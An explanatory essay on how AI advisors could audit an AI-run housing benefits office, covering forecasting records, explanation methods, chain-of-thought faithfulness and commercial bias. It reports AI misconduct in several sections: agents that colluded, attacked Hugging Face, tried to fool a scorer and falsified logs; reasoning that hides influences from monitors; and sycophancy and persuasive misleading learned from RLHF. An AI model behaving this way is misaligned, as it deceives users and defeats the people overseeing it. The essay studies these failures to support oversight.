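Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments between AI bots and experienced human forecasters, whom it calls Pros. In the spring of 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten Pros forecast 99 of the same questions, with their answers hidden from the bots. Metaculus formed a team from the ten bots that did best on the other questions. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy, the bot team scored −1.25 against the Pros, up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*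 (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the following season, a gap far too small to show that the Pros were better. Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so adding more bots made the forecast worse.

Other results point the same way. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the humans in that comparison made their forecasts in 2024 and have not competed since. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest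 in the outcome, but the institute lists the same weakness among its caveats and planned a new human round for the autumn.

A re-analysis by Dominus (2026) matters more for advisors. ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price on questions it takes from prediction markets. Of the forecasters with enough finished questions to test, 442 did worse than that price, and none reliably beat it. A forecaster could do well by staying close to other people's estimate. An advisor predicting what the housing office will do next month has no market price to follow.

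Still, these records are good evidence that people can test an opaque advisor by its results, and a city could do the same. It could ask the advisor each month which pending claims the office will refuse, then score its predictions when the letters go out. It could also run the advisor on last year's files with the outcomes hidden, as AI forecasting firms do with past news. Forethought warns that it is hard to keep the answers out of such tests, because people edit old documents and the later version may reveal the outcome. A housing file corrected after an appeal would have this problem.

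A good score next month would show that the advisor can predict the office's decisions. But an advisor that averaged deposits as the office does would predict the refusals perfectly and would not flag them as mistakes.

### Questions with no answer key

The councillor mostly wants to know whether decisions are right, why they are changing, and what would happen if the committee changed the rules. Forecasting researchers have had trouble with the last kind of question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes a conditional forecast, such as how the economy will do if the Democrats win, from the causal question of whether a Democratic win would hurt it. A bad economy might make the Democrats win, so an accurate conditional forecast could still mislead people about the effect of a win. If the Democrats do win, researchers can score the conditional forecast, but they can't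 score an answer to the causal question because they can't observe the same year with the other result.

One answer is to forecast many combinations of circumstances and change only the one of interest. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing whether AI can do this well in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and watch what follows. A city could copy the method by running invented claims through a test copy of its agents under the old and the new rule. This would show what the agents do, but not how claimants and employers respond, for instance whether employers start paying late wages at a different time of year.

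Answers to long-range questions can't be checked against outcomes until it is too late for the check to help. Forethought expects no real outcomes to train on for forecasts more than a year ahead, and proposes using shorter forecasts to learn which kinds of argument tend to lead to the truth. It also proposes having a team make an AI as subtly misleading as possible, to see whether the people it advises notice. If they don't, an advisor's good record on ordinary questions gives little assurance that it won't mislead people on rare and important ones.

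An advisor's track record in one field may also not carry over to another. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and in mid-2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem in mathematics, such as the Riemann Hypothesis, that year. Both start from how often similar things have happened before, which may be why both were wrong.

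Institutions also make the advisor harder to check. Whether the £900 counts as autumn income depends on the written policy and, if the policy is vague, on how a tribunal reads it. Answers come mostly from people who appeal, so they leave out the man whom the office pays by mistake. Acting on a warning can also remove the evidence for it, since a councillor who fixes the rule in time will never see the wrongful refusals her advisor predicted. And a city that can't afford human reviewers may ask a third AI to decide which decisions were correct. The advisor would then score well for repeating the mistakes the AIs share.

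For decisions on individual claims, the city can make its own answer key. It could pick 200 claims at random, appealed or not, and have caseworkers work out each one from the payslips and the policy before they see what either AI concluded. If 5.5% of all claims are wrong and undetected, the sample will contain about 11 of them, and if 1% are, it will contain about two. A sample of 200 is enough to tell a useful advisor from one that mostly repeats the office's mistakes, provided the city still employs people who can work out a claim by hand.

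## Can an AI advisor find out why an AI-run system acted as it did?

Caseworkers who work out 200 claims by hand will learn which decisions are wrong. To learn why, someone has to trace the refusals back to the averaging and the back pay. How far an advisor can do that depends on whether it can see only the decisions, or also the logs and records behind them, the system's own account of its reasons, or even what goes on inside the model.

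Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, offers a way to put a number on what the evidence leaves out. If C stands for the true causes of an outcome and O for what one can observe, the "observability gap" is

1 − I(O; C) / H(C),

where H(C) is the uncertainty about the cause before anyone looks at the evidence, and I(O; C) is the amount of that uncertainty that the evidence removes.

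Suppose there are four equally likely causes for the warehouse worker's income going over the limit: a lasting pay rise, the back pay, a one-off gift from a relative, or another person's regular wages entered in her file. That is 2 bits of uncertainty. A letter that gives only "income above the limit" would be the same in all four cases, so it removes no uncertainty and the gap is 1. A record of her monthly deposits would show whether the extra money came every month or only once. That would rule out two of the causes, removing 1 bit and leaving a gap of ½. Her payslips would identify the cause, reducing the gap to 0.

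### Decisions alone

An advisor can learn more from many decisions than from one letter. Suppose the councillor collects refusal letters and bank statements from people who complained. The warehouse worker's refusal fits at least two theories. The agents may average three months of deposits, which gives £1,900, or look only at the latest month, which gives £2,500. The decision on a claimant with the same wages and £500 of back pay in November would rule out one of these theories. Averaging would put him just under the limit, so the office would pay him, but his latest month alone would be £2,100, so under the other theory it would refuse. The advisor can tell the councillor to look for such a person. If the agents do average, though, he was paid and didn't complain, so he won't be among the people whose letters she collected.

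If the advisor has worked out the rule, or can run invented claims through a copy of the agents, it can also give a counterfactual explanation, which states the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. The agents added up £5,700 of deposits and divided by three. To come in at the limit of £1,800, the total had to be £5,400, which is £300 less. Any of these changes would have been enough:

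- The employer owed her £600 in back pay, not £900.
- She earned £1,500 a month, not £1,600.
- The employer paid the £900 a few days later, in December.

All three are true, and which describes the smallest change depends on how one weighs a pound of monthly wages against a pound of back pay or a week's delay. "You would have qualified on £1,500 a month" accurately describes how the agents behave, but it is terrible advice, because she might ask for fewer shifts when the city's own policy entitles her to the benefit on £1,600. She can't learn from any of the three that the office made a mistake, because each changes her circumstances and leaves the agents' rule alone. To expose the mistake, the advisor would have to change the rule and keep her circumstances as they were.

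Other methods divide responsibility for a decision among its inputs, and they can disagree about a single refusal. One method is to calculate each payment's share of the £5,700. Her wages make up £4,800, or 84%, so by this method they are the main reason. Another is to compare the three months with three ordinary months of hers, and then the back pay accounts for the whole excess. A third is to remove one payment at a time and run the claim again. She qualifies without the back pay, but she also qualifies without her October wages, since the average falls to £1,367. By this method, the two payments look equally responsible.

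Each calculation is correct. The comparison with ordinary months is the most useful to the councillor because it picks out the payment that the written policy treats differently. But an advisor that simply reports "the main reason" has chosen a method, perhaps without telling her, and this leaves some room for bias if the city is paying for the advisor.

### Logs and records

With logs, the advisor could skip most of this investigation. If the city keeps a record of the payments the estimating agent read, the calculation it ran and the £1,900 it passed on, the advisor can find the averaging at once, and the councillor can confirm it with a calculator.

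A log of this kind may still not show why the agent averaged. Somebody may have put the three-month average in the agent's instructions, the agent may have misread a vague clause in the policy, or the underlying model may average by default. The councillor needs to know which, because each cause has a different fix. The city can delete a bad instruction or rewrite a vague clause. If the model averages by default, the city has to spell out the right rule and then test whether the agent follows it.

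### The system's own reasons

The advisor could next ask the estimating agent to explain its decision. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, called a chain of thought, which the advisor could read. This reasoning is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards because the agent wrote it while deciding, but it can leave out factors that influenced the answer.

Researchers can't look up a model's true reason for an answer, so they plant one and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples. In one version they reordered the options so that the right answer in every example was "(A)". The models then leaned towards (A) on the new question, but they justified the wrong answer on its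 merits and didn't mention the pattern. Across 13 reasoning tasks, this nudge and others, such as a user suggesting an answer, cut accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

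The housing office's records could easily contain such a hint. Suppose a caseworker once typed "probably over the limit" in the warehouse worker's file. The agent might choose the higher of two plausible figures because of that note, while its reasoning discusses only her deposits. An advisor that reads the reasoning would report that the agent averaged her deposits and miss the note. To detect the note's influence, someone has to delete it and rerun the claim several times, since the agent may not give the same answer each time.

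Newer models have not made this easier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of the model that OpenAI released in September 2026 as its most capable. In one set of tests, Astra did a task and a second model, the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done. The monitor saw only Astra's reasoning, only its actions and answers, or everything. In some tests OpenAI planted a hint, and the monitor had to judge whether it changed Astra's answer. When the monitor saw only the reasoning, it generally did worse on Astra than on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra wrote less reasoning, and sometimes none. However, the monitor was itself GPT-5.6 Sol, which may find reasoning in its own style easier to follow.

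On most tests the gap closed when OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length. It remained on a set of health questions where the planted influence was a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". Astra's final answers on the same test acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did. So a model's explanation to the user can become more faithful while its reasoning becomes less so, and an advisor with access to both should compare them.

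OpenAI also measured how well models can shape their reasoning on request, for instance by avoiding certain words. When the chain of thought ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens (word fragments), Astra complied 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol managed it in 16.1% of cases, and the older GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%. In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. Its reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near the window, and it still gave the right answer.

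Nobody would instruct a housing agent to do this. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text, and reports that it breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. But models can do increasingly more without written reasoning, and averaging three deposits takes very little reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways to audit a model besides examining its chain of thought.

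An agent can also be wrong about why its own actions work. Chacón Sartori had language models tune compilers, which turn source code into running programs, and choose the settings that govern how a machine-learning model trains. When the models could observe little of what drove the results, they did better at acting than at explaining, by 31 percentage points. When they could observe a lot, they did better at explaining, by 30 points, and correctly diagnosed problems that they then failed to fix. Their explanations were coherent in both cases. This is one author's work on two narrow technical tasks, and the estimate of the total difference between the two conditions is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 33 to 91 points. If the finding holds more widely, it applies to advisors too. The councillor's advisor could explain the averaging correctly and still recommend a change that doesn't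 work, such as raising the limit.

### Reconstructing what 1,200 agents did

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages during a test of hacking skills. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days on its premises investigating what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings. Two of the researchers worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The third was Ryan Greenblatt, who had argued on LessWrong that powerful people would ask AI advisors whether they were losing control.

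The investigators had far better evidence than the councillor is likely to get. OpenAI gave them about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and raw reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The three investigators could not read all that in six days, so they had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol read it for them. The work used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

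The agents' reasoning suggested that most of them attacked a site that stores datasets, in the middle of a test, mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Without that reasoning, the attack looks like an attempt to steal the answers. The agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail anyone who had cheated, so they went to great lengths to fool it. OpenAI ran no such check. Logs of the agents' actions alone would have given little hint of this false belief.

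The investigators' AI helpers were useful but made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators took some time to catch such errors and expect that others remain. The helpers also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the helper's summary never made clear that this was deceptive. A second helper reviewed the episode and suggested that the first helper might have overstated the problem, since the other agents had approved the change.

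About 5% of the agents in the attack were themselves GPT-5.6 Sol, so the investigators were relying on a model to report candidly on what its own copies had done. They noticed no lies but wrote that they couldn't rule them out. They thought a reasonable human with enough time would have avoided most of the helpers' mistakes, but that the investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in six days without them. A councillor who has to understand thousands of claims faces a similar choice between relying on an unreliable AI to read them and having nobody read them.

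The investigators could at least check how complete their evidence was. On their first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. They asked how OpenAI had chosen them, and for the third visit it supplied 1,196, found by a simple search for any agent that had touched the main message board. The report changed substantially as a result. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that their set covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board, though many transcripts had pieces missing. An auditor of the housing office could similarly pick 100 refusal letters at random and check that each has a matching calculation in the logs.

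In at least 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified the record of which command it had run. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious experiment, but a skilful forgery would be hard to spot. If an AI-run system can write to its own logs, an advisor that reads them depends on the system's honesty.

The investigators also couldn't explain why many agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July. OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved, so they couldn't question it or run it again with one thing changed, the method that the faithfulness studies depend on. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from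 the published report, and it limited verbatim quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators state that, except where they note otherwise, nothing OpenAI removed was important to their conclusions, but other readers can't check this.

### Inside the model

Interpretability research examines a model's internal computation instead of relying on what the model writes. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the one. Both methods give 95, so checking the answer could not have shown that the explanation was false.

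With this kind of access, an advisor might discover that the caseworker's note affected the income estimate even though the agent's reasoning never mentions it. The technique is still patchy, and Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It also requires the model's internal files. If a city rents its agents from a company over the internet, neither the city nor the councillor's advisor has those files. Even if she had them, the councillor would be trusting the researchers' tools instead of the agent's explanation.

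Examining the system's internal activity would add little to a good log and the ability to run the claim again with the note deleted, if the aim is to explain one refused claim. It would matter more for a system that can do most of its work without writing anything down. OpenAI says it is investigating alternatives to reading the chain of thought, including monitoring internal activity.

### What the law lets the claimant demand

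How much an advisor gets to see depends partly on the law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a machine alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment firm, had automatically rated her a bad risk. The firm told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", but the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, which contradicted the decision. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the firm had not explained enough, and the firm sent her nothing more.

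The CJEU held that she has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Austrian court could accept a counterfactual explanation, meaning an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the score the firm sent her differed from her real rating, the firm must also explain how it reached the real one. If the firm claims trade secrets, it must show the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much she may see. Austria's general rule against access in such cases was unlawful.

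If the housing office were in the EU, the warehouse worker could demand to know which payments the agents had counted and how they had reached £1,900, and an advisor could find the mistake from that. A counterfactual alone, such as "you would have qualified on £1,500 a month", would help her much less. If a court accepted it as sufficient, the city could comply without mentioning the back pay.

The judges wanted explanations to be brief because they had a human reader in mind. A claimant with an AI advisor might be better served by the formula, which the advisor could rerun with one payment changed. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had similarly recommended that the firm disclose the formula, the values it had assigned to the woman, and a list of scores from the six months on either side of hers, so that she could check the explanation. The CJEU did not give her a right to all of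 that. Other customers' data and any trade secrets would go to the regulator or a court first.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as deciding who gets public benefits. It covers cases in which an official makes the final decision based on the AI's output, which the GDPR right might not. An amending law has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), so Article 86 will probably do little for claimants before then.

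Both rights belong to the person affected by the decision, so the councillor and the journalist can't use them to find out why refusals are rising unless enough claimants pass on what they receive. City officials can also explain only what they know. If none of them has noticed the averaging, the official who answers the warehouse worker's request will either copy out the written policy, which the agents didn't follow, or ask an AI.

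## Whose interests shape what an AI advisor says?

Whichever AI the official asks, a company trained it and somebody pays for it. Training can make an advisor's answers wrong even if everyone involved means well, because developers train models on measurable stand-ins for what they want, such as users' approval in place of truth. The answers can also be wrong because an owner, an advertiser or a government would rather people heard something else.

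### How approval becomes flattery

Chatbots commonly learn from people's opinions of their answers through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. People see two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would pick.
3. The chatbot writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely.

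This procedure doesn't require anyone to know which answer is true. True answers earn more reward if the raters can recognize them, but otherwise answers that agree with the raters may earn more. The result is sycophancy, an AI's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

A slight preference can have a large effect. Suppose the councillor voted for the automated housing office and asks her advisor whether it is working well. Before RLHF, the advisor is equally likely to reassure her or to bring up the complaints, and raters prefer reassurance 54% of the time. In the usual statistical model of such choices, the reassuring answer then earns ln(0.54/0.46) ≈ 0.16 more reward. Training typically maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. If it runs to completion, it multiplies the odds of the reassuring answer by

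e^(0.16/β),

where β sets the size of the penalty. With β at 0.2, the advisor ends up reassuring her 69% of the time, and with β at 0.05, 96%. Developers can counteract this with other rewards, for instance for accuracy.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

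OpenAI's automated tests of the ChatGPT update had looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company followed the users' response. It finished the release on a Friday, realised by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions widespread complaints, including that the model supported delusions. In its first statement, quoted in Willison (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

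The public noticed because the flattery was blatant. A councillor whose advisor merely plays down complaints about a system she voted for would probably find the advice sensible.

### Learning to be convincing

Approval training can also make wrong answers harder to recognise. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had a model read a long passage, choose between two answers to a question about it, and argue for its choice. People with the same passage had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. The researchers then trained the model with a reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two chatbots.

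After training, people approved of the model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often, although it was hardly more accurate. On questions it got wrong both before and after training, they accepted 70.2% of its answers, up from 46.7%. In a similar experiment on computer programs, evaluators had ten minutes and could run their own tests, and the share of faulty programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

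Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves. Afterwards they were consistent, and the model supported them with selective quotations or more plausible invented statistics. The faulty programs became harder to read and passed the tests that evaluators thought to write. Nobody had asked for these changes. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of a proxy for it, the models misled people far less often, which suggests that the proxy was the cause.

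These were small models, even for 2024. The researchers also built part of the problem into the programming experiment by basing rewards on only the two simplest tests, to imitate a hurried human. Someone who could spend an afternoon on one refused claim would do better than the evaluators did. But a councillor who has to read her advisor's account of rising refusals between two meetings is in roughly the same position as the evaluators.

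### How much of the blame approval training deserves

More recent measurements suggest that sycophancy starts before approval training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models whose developers publish the versions saved after each stage of training. Each model already had at least 92% of its final sycophancy score after supervised fine-tuning, the stage before approval training, in which a model learns from examples of good replies. Approval training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five.

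In one test, Yang and colleagues measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user pushes back. OLMo 3 did so 60.5% of the time after fine-tuning and 67.9% in its final version, while SmolLM3's rate fell from 53.4% to 42.6%. They conclude that developers, who choose the training examples, may bear more responsibility than the people who rate answers. But all three models they tested are small, and companies like OpenAI don't publish the intermediate versions that outsiders would need to repeat the test on their models.

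*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study of three large collections of human ratings, counts agreement as sycophancy only when the user's claim doesn't deserve it. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 points, and the margin was often widest where the user was right. The 8.6-point margin is from Chatbot Arena and, with ties split evenly, gives about the 54% in the councillor's example. For false claims about morals or relationships, though, Arena voters favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while raters in a project that sought out people from five countries slightly penalised it. So a developer who wants an honest advisor can do a good deal by choosing the raters and their instructions carefully.

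When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 points on average across 14 models. An advisor with a record of the councillor's campaign for the automated office may therefore assess the office less reliably than one with no information about her. She could ask the same question from a fresh account, or say that she opposed the office, and see whether the answer changes.

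Some of these choices are commercial. Companies want chatbots that people enjoy using, but training a model to be warm can make it less accurate and more sycophantic, as Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher showed in a 2026 *Nature* paper.

### Advertising

In February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. It promised in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that ads "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". It also promised to keep conversations private from advertisers. By 21 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, the ads were available in 89 countries, more than 100,000 advertisers had bought them, and over 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week. Only the free plan and the cheap Go plan carry ads, so a claimant who has just lost her housing benefit will probably see them, while a councillor with a council subscription won't.

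Anthropic has decided against advertising in Claude. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of a user who can't sleep. An assistant without ads would look for the likely cause, while an ad-funded one would also have a reason to consider whether the conversation could lead to a sale. The company adds that even ads kept separate from the answers reward a developer for prolonging conversations, when the most useful exchange might be short. Anthropic earns its money from subscriptions and business contracts, so its argument is also good marketing. It concedes that other companies may reasonably choose differently, and promises to explain any change to this policy.

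OpenAI's promise depends on users being able to tell an ad from an answer. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats* reports that within a few months the ads went from a shaded box with a prominent "sponsored" label to no box and an inconspicuous label at the side. An OpenAI spokesperson told the magazine that people shouldn't have to guess whether something is an ad. In September the company began testing agents sponsored by businesses, according to Geo News' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) quotes the company as wanting to find "more native ways" for businesses to reach users. Google goes further and plans to put sponsored recommendations inside AI-generated answers, according to Business Today's *Google's Search growth slips to 12%*.

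None of this is evidence that an advertiser has ever changed one of ChatGPT's answers. But Tang and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that put personalised product promotions in its replies and tested it on 179 people. The participants had trouble noticing the ads and rated replies with unlabelled ads more highly. Once they learned about the ads, they called them manipulative and trusted the chatbot less. If a firm that handles benefit appeals for a fee sponsors the warehouse worker's answer, she may hire it before learning that she could appeal without it.

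### Owners, deployers and governments

A company also has an interest in what its AI tells people about the company. Shulman raised this with his question about asking ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI. Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, worries that AI companies have a strong incentive to make their advisors subtly play down catastrophic risks from AI, though he gives no evidence that any has done so. This slant would be hard to detect in a single answer. Forethought suggests comparing an AI's answers to questions that differ only in what they imply for its maker. For example, one could ask ChatGPT whether governments should inspect drug factories before production starts, then ask the same about AI laboratories, and have people who don't know which AI wrote the answers compare how much weight each answer gives to the costs. Some difference would be reasonable because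 drugs and AI differ, so the comparison would work best with many pairs of questions and several companies' models.

In July 2025, users noticed that when they asked xAI's Grok for its opinion on contentious subjects such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it sometimes searched for what its owner, Musk, had posted about them before it answered. Users who got Grok to reveal its instructions found none that told it to do this. xAI said that Grok, when asked what it thought, reasoned that an AI has no opinions, so it looked up its maker's opinions and tried to match them. The company then changed the instructions to tell Grok to reach its own view. If xAI's account is right, a model can favour its owner without being told to. Shulman had hoped that conservatives would trust Grok because of who made it, but that trust could also lead them to mistake its owner's opinions for independent advice.

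Most people use AI through a business other than its developer, and that business gives it instructions that users don't see. If the city puts an advisor on its benefits website, it might tell the advisor to explain refusals from the written policy and not to discuss errors in the system. The advisor would then be following its instructions perfectly when it told the warehouse worker that her income was over the limit. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which guides the model's training, lets a business restrict what Claude talks about but not turn it against users. Claude should also tell people when it can't help with something, so that they can go elsewhere. A rule like this would help the worker if the advisor said it couldn't discuss errors, but it would help less if the advisor explained the refusal and left the errors out.

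Governments can set the limits too. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese chatbots such as DeepSeek have declined to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. In July 2025 Donald Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order does not regulate private chatbots, but it gives developers that want federal contracts a reason to care about the government's idea of neutrality.

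### How much a biased advisor can tell you

A councillor who knows her advisor is biased can allow for the bias but will still lose information. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982).

Suppose the council can spend up to £1 million on checking housing decisions, and the company that supplies the councillor's advisor also sells checking tools. The right amount is equally likely to be anything from nothing to £1 million, and only the advisor knows it. The councillor wants to spend exactly that amount, while the company wants her to spend £50,000 more. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between what she spends and what that side wants her to spend. As a fraction of £1 million, the advisor's bias b is 0.05.

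If she believed every figure, the company would gain by having the advisor add £50,000. She would expect this and subtract it, the advisor would have to add more, and she could no longer learn anything from exact figures. But she can still learn something from vague reports. The advisor might say only that the problem deserves "a little", "a fair amount" or "a lot", with each phrase covering a range of sums, and she would spend the middle of the range.

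She can believe these reports only if the company never gains by shifting her into a neighbouring range. So when the right amount falls exactly on the boundary aᵢ between two ranges, the company must be equally happy with either report. Its preferred sum, aᵢ + b, then has to lie halfway between the two midpoints:

aᵢ + b = ½ × [(aᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ)/2 + (aᵢ + aᵢ₊₁)/2].

This rearranges to

aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ = (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁) + 4b,

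which means that every range is wider than the one below it by 4b. If there are N ranges and the lowest has width d, their widths add up to Nd + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since d has to be more than zero, the most reports the advisor can use is the largest whole number N for which

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

| Bias b | Extra spending the company wants | Value of 2N(N − 1)b | Most reports | Her typical error |
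|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | £10,000 | 0.84 for N = 7, 1.12 for N = 8 | 7 | £57,000 |
| 0.05 | £50,000 | 0.6 for N = 3, 1.2 for N = 4 | 3 | £126,000 |
| 0.25 | £250,000 | exactly 1 for N = 2 | 1 | £289,000 |

The typical error is the root-mean-square difference between what she spends and the right amount. With a bias of 0.05, "a little" covers amounts up to £133,000, "a fair amount" covers £133,000 to £467,000, and "a lot" covers everything above that. The highest range is the widest because the company always wants her to spend more, so she has the most reason to distrust a high figure. With a bias of 0.25, she learns nothing and spends £500,000 whatever the advisor tells her.

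The councillor might do better to let the company decide instead of asking its advice. It would overspend by £50,000 every time, which is less than her typical error of £126,000 when she interprets its reports. Wouter Dessein showed in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) that delegating a decision can beat asking for advice when the bias is small enough. This is awkward for anyone who hopes that advisors will keep people in charge. But the councillor would have to know how biased the company is, and trust that its bias won't grow once she stops checking.

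Crawford and Sobel's result applies to claims that the listener can't verify. When an advisor can support a claim with evidence the listener can check, such as a payslip, its bias hardly matters. The listener in their model also knows exactly what the advisor wants, whereas someone using a chatbot usually doesn't.

### Commissions

The economists Roman Inderst and Marco Ottaviani studied advisers whom sellers pay, such as mortgage brokers. *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (2012) models an adviser who has some idea which of two products suits a customer. The adviser earns commissions but also cares whether the advice is suitable, perhaps because bad advice damages the adviser's reputation or leads to legal claims.

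In a simplified version, product A pays £20 more in commission than B, and an unsuitable recommendation costs the adviser £100. If q is the probability that A is the right product, recommending A earns an expected 20 − 100(1 − q) and recommending B earns −100q. The adviser therefore recommends A whenever q is above 40%, including when q is between 40% and 50% and B would probably suit the customer better. If the extra commission rises to £100, the adviser recommends A to everyone.

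An AI advisor might lose much less than £100 by giving bad advice. If it sends a claimant to a firm that charges to handle her appeal, and she wins, she may never learn that she could have appealed for free, so she won't trust the advisor any less. A legal duty of loyalty to the user would increase the advisor's loss from bad advice.

Commissions can also do some good. *How (Not) to Pay for Advice* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2012) found that commissions can give an adviser a reason to find out which product suits a wary customer, but that high prices and commissions become a way to exploit customers who naively think the advice is unbiased. Making advisers disclose commissions can protect naive customers, while banning commissions could leave advisers with less reason to learn about the products. Likewise, ads pay for a free chatbot that many claimants could not otherwise afford, and banning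 ads might leave them with a worse advisor or none. Harm arises mostly when users don't realise that someone else is paying, a problem that also occurs under the issuer-pays model, in which the seller of a security pays for its credit rating.

### What holds the bias in check

Companies do respond to embarrassment. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic update three days after finishing the release, and xAI changed Grok's instructions within days. In both cases users could see the fault, because ChatGPT's flattery was extravagant and Grok displayed its searches. It is harder to say whether concern for reputation restrains companies when users can't see the bias. OpenAI (2026) reported that ads had no impact on its measures of consumer trust. That might mean the ads are harmless, but people in Tang's experiment also trusted the chatbot until they learned about its ads.

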